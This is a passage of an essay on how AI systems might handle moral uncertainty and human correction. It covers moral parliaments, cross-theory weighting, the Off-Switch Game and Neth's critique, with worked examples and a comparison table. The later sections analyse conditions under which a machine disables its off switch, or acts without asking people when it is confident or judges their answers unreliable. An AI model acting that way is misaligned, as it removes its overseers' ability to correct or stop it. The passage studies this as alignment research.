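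A *moral parliament* replaces the sum with negotiation. In Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's proposal, each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. With simple majority voting, a theory with 70 per cent of the seats would win every time, so Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide. Delegates for a theory with few seats can then give way on issues that matter little to them in return for support on those that matter more. Kolker and colleagues describe a similar system for AI, proposed by Ecoffet and Lehman, in which each theory has a limited number of votes to use over time. This stops a theory from gaining influence by claiming enormous stakes, which is a drawback when the claim is right. The results may also depend on the bargaining rules, which somebody has to choose.

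Szabo and Modgil argue that confidence in a theory should also depend on the situation. A firefighting robot with little time to think is bad at predicting the effects of saving a store of insulin, so they would give utilitarianism less weight when judging that act. They show that this can violate the seemingly obvious principle that an act that is better under every theory should be better overall. Suppose saving the insulin scores 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under a duty-based theory, while saving a patient scores 8 and 1. If utilitarianism gets a weight of 0.1 for the insulin and 0.5 for the patient, and the duty-based theory gets the rest, the totals are 2.8 and 4.5. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though saving the insulin scores higher under both theories.

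Szabo and Modgil think this may be acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. I am less sure, because the verdict depends on where each theory's scale starts. Adding 8 to both duty-based scores doesn't change that theory's advice, but it changes the totals to 10 and 8.5, so the robot saves the insulin.

A debate that continued in 2026 concerns moral theories that cannot rank the options. Someone might be 90 per cent confident in a utilitarian view on which distant effects are so hard to foresee that kicking a puppy could have an expected value anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, compared with not kicking it. She gives the other 10 per cent to an ordinary theory on which kicking it is wrong by 10 units. The combined expected value is anywhere from −901 to 899, so the first theory's inability to rank the options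 leaves her unable to say that kicking the puppy is worse.

*Moral Uncertainty* offers a way round this problem, but it does not work for someone with high confidence in the theory that cannot rank the options. Approval voting works even in that case. Each theory votes for every act it permits, and its vote is weighted by the person's confidence in it. If she puts 90 per cent of her confidence in theories that permit kicking a puppy and the rest in theories that forbid it, not kicking gets 100 per cent of the votes and kicking gets 90. But this method ignores the stakes. If she were 51 per cent confident that eating shrimp is a harmless pleasure, approval voting would have her eat them, even if the other 49 per cent went to a theory on which eating them is a grave wrong.

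The newest proposal extends bracketing from people to theories. The decision-maker leaves out the theories that cannot compare two acts and weighs the rest by confidence and stakes. This gives the right answer about the puppy. However, a theory she barely believes can determine her decision if it is the only one that can compare the acts, and the result may depend on how she divides her views into separate theories.

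### Letting people correct the objective

A decision-maker who weighs moral theories must still interpret them alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that machines should try to satisfy human preferences instead of pursuing a fixed objective. They should start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, tests this idea in a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0. The robot aims for the outcome that is best for the human but does not know what the action is worth to her.

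If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because it keeps all the good results and replaces the bad ones with 0. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better. A robot certain of its objective has no reason to wait for a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the result with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice agrees, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

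Neth objects that people sometimes give misleading answers. They lie, deceive themselves, or speak over a bad line. Suppose Rob is more confident, with values from −10 to 90. Asking is then worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always right, and booking is worth 40. If a share *e* of her answers is wrong, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should book without asking once *e* passes about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation for the less confident Rob gives a much higher limit:

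| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, if answers are always right | Share of wrong answers at which Rob stops asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But Neth points out that designers made machines uncertain about their objective because they could not specify the right one, and now they have to specify the right starting beliefs about it, which may be just as hard. A confident machine might not ask anyone before carrying out a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange.

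Neth also argues that a machine may not value information. The proof assumes that it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and an advanced machine would take into account that its updating might go wrong. Machines that use imprecise probabilities, or give special weight to the worst case, may also refuse free information because it could mislead them. Designers who add a worst-case rule for safety could therefore weaken the machine's reason to defer.

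Neth shows that deference is not guaranteed, but the 31 per cent figure suggests that a machine with real doubts would defer despite many human mistakes. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. It also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, so deference is least reliable when a machine is confidently wrong.

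The model treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that a robot can have other reasons to disable the switch if it and the human each see only part of the situation.

### Which errors each method addresses

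| Method | Wrong measurement | Mis-specified objective | Wrong prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop or change the proxy | Helps if there is an independent check | Helps if people notice the loss in time | Helps if the effects appear soon |
| Satisfice | Little help | Protects only values with a threshold | Little help |
| Quantilize | Limits harm to 1/*q* times the ordinary level | The same limit | The same limit, but weaker over many linked choices |
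| Prepare for the worst objective | Helps if the range includes the true value | Helps if the set includes the true objective | Helps only if the set also covers different predictions |
| Weigh moral theories | No help | Helps if the theories are comparable | No help |
| Let people correct the objective | Helps if people report their welfare accurately | Helps if the machine stays unsure and people's answers are reliable | Helps if people foresee the effects better |
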